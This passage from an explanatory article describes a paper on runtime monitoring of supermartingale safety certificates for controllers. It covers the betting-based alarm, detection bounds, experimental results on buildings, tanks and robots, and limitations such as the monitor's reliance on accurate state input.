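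The check in the new environment can also miss this problem. The system model samples the environment's effect on each image anew at every step. If errors at a new airport have the same average rates but last longer, comparing the rates alone won't reveal the difference.

### Monitoring a certificate during operation

A model that is accurate at first can become wrong when a motor wears out or the weather changes. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, a paper from October 2026, tests whether a certificate still holds while the system runs. A single rise in the certificate V doesn't show that it has stopped holding, because the condition limits only V's average change.

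The monitor uses a betting argument like the one for confidence sequences. It starts with an imaginary dollar. After each step it calculates a score W, which is the change in V minus the change that the certificate allows, divided by a number that keeps W from falling below −1. The monitor chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 before it sees the score, and then multiplies its wealth by

1 + λW.

If the certificate's condition holds, W is at most 0 on average, so the bets are never favourable. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20 dollars. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

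In the paper's example, a robot climbs towards a target, and the certificate is its distance from the target. Each step moves it 0.01 units forward or makes it slip 0.01 units back. In the model, the chance of slipping is 25%. The paper's scoring gives W = 0.75 for a slip and W = −0.25 for a forward step. With a constant stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step by 0.875. If the robot slips as often as the model predicts, the wealth tends to shrink. If it slips half the time, the wealth typically reaches 20 dollars after about 32 steps.

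Smaller violations take much longer to detect. Suppose the average score is at least ε and no score exceeds 1. With a constant stake of ε/2, the paper proves that the monitor raises an alarm with probability at least 95% within

(8/ε²) × ln 400

steps. This is about 770 steps for ε = 0.25 and about 480,000 for ε = 0.01. These are guarantees for the worst case, and detection is often faster.

The experiments compare three ways of choosing the stake from earlier scores. One gives all the scores in its memory equal weight, another favours recent scores, and the third favours scores from states near the current one. The next table shows how many of 50 runs led to an alarm, with the median delay in steps where at least half of them did:

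| Change to the system | Equal weight | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building loses 8% of its heating | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building loses 12% of its heating | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller loses 5% of its control input | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller loses 20% of its control input | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

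Favouring nearby states helps when the certificate fails in only part of the state space. In the building, for example, the condition holds on average along the run but fails in some regions, so the other two methods never detect the problem.

The paper also tests 16 neural controllers and certificates from Badings and colleagues, under changed conditions. When the monitor tested only whether the certificate rose on average, the method that favours nearby states raised an alarm in 43.1% of runs, while the other two methods did so in about 11%.

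The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate still holds. The monitor collects no data on states the system doesn't visit. An alarm after 732 steps is useful for a building that cools slowly, but a robot near the edge of a platform could fall within a few steps. Carrying the wealth over between runs would preserve the limit on false alarms and let evidence build up over many short runs, though some robots might fall before the alarm. The paper leaves the response to an alarm as future work.

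The monitor also needs the system's true state as input. If it took the aeroplane's heading from TaxiNet, bad light that made every heading look left would give the monitor the same wrong heading as the controller. An independent sensor could avoid this, as long as the same conditions don't affect it.
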